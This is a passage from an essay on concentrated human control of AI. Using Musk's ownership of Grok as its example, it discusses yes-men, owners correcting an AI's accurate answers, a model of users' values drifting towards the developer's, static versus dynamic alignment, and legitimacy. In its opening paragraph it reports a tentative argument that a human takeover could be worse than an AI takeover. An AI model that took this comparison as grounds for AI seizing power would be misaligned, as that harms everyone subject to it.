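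Davidson nevertheless suggests tentatively, in a rough note, that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover. People willing to seize total power are probably more self-obsessed and ruthless than average, some are vengeful or sadistic, and humans also make enormous blunders. This argument applies better to the leader of a coup than to Musk, who gained control lawfully through the company's share structure. However, a lawful owner's powers can pass to heirs whom nobody chose for their judgment.

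Even a well-meaning controller needs other people to point out mistakes. *The value of moral diversity* warns that someone who takes power alone could be surrounded by yes-men who depend on their ruler and won't argue for different values. In *AI centralization and the One Ring*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that people behave decently partly because they depend on others with similar amounts of power. Great power removes that dependence and attracts people who want power for the wrong reasons.

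A sole controller can fix an AI's errors quickly, but only those he recognises as errors. In June 2025, Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about political violence, even though the answer was right. If an owner relies on an AI for advice and also corrects it whenever it disagrees with him, he gradually loses a way to find out when he is wrong.

One outlook could also become entrenched among users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) shows how in a simple mathematical model, where V is a user's values, M is the AI's and C is the fixed values its developer has chosen. The user's values drift towards the AI's at a rate of α(M − V), where α is the strength of the AI's influence. If training holds the AI's values at a mixture of the developer's and the user's, M = wC + (1 − w)V, where w is the weight on the developer's, the drift becomes αw(C − V). Every user then drifts towards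 C, whatever values they started with. If a user's surroundings pull equally hard in their own direction, the user ends up halfway between those surroundings and C, and any two users from different surroundings end up half as far apart as they would have been without the AI.

This is a calculation from assumptions, and the real pull may be as weak as the covert argument's was in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The result also applies to any developer with fixed values, whether one person or a committee chose them. Several competing AIs would pull their users towards different points, so one company dominating the market might make opinions more uniform than one person owning a company would.

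The same problem arises with values that shape the long-term future. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, considering moral diversity alone, the best number of people to share power is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate weighs against sole control, and almost as heavily against control by Anthropic's seven founders or any ordinary board of directors.

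How long an owner's outlook lasts in an AI depends on whether its alignment is static or dynamic, a distinction drawn by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. An AI with static alignment keeps the goals its owner had at one time, even if the owner later changes his mind, while an AI with dynamic alignment adopts the owner's new goals. Dynamic alignment allows correction, but it also makes the AI more useful for long and complicated misuse.

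A controller could avoid all these dangers and still lack the consent of the people affected. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. The essay argues that usefulness doesn't create this belief, and gives the example of social media, which people found useful without accepting its authority. On this definition, a popular owner could have legitimacy without asking anyone's permission. Cotton-Barratt's objection is harder to meet. If one organisation controls the most powerful AI, he writes, everyone else lives "at their sufferance", and this may be bad even if the organisation is kind, just as slavery is bad even under a kind master.

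The objection is weak against Grok today because anyone who dislikes how Musk runs it can use another chatbot. It would apply to an AI that decided who received welfare payments or could cross a border, since the people affected could not opt out.
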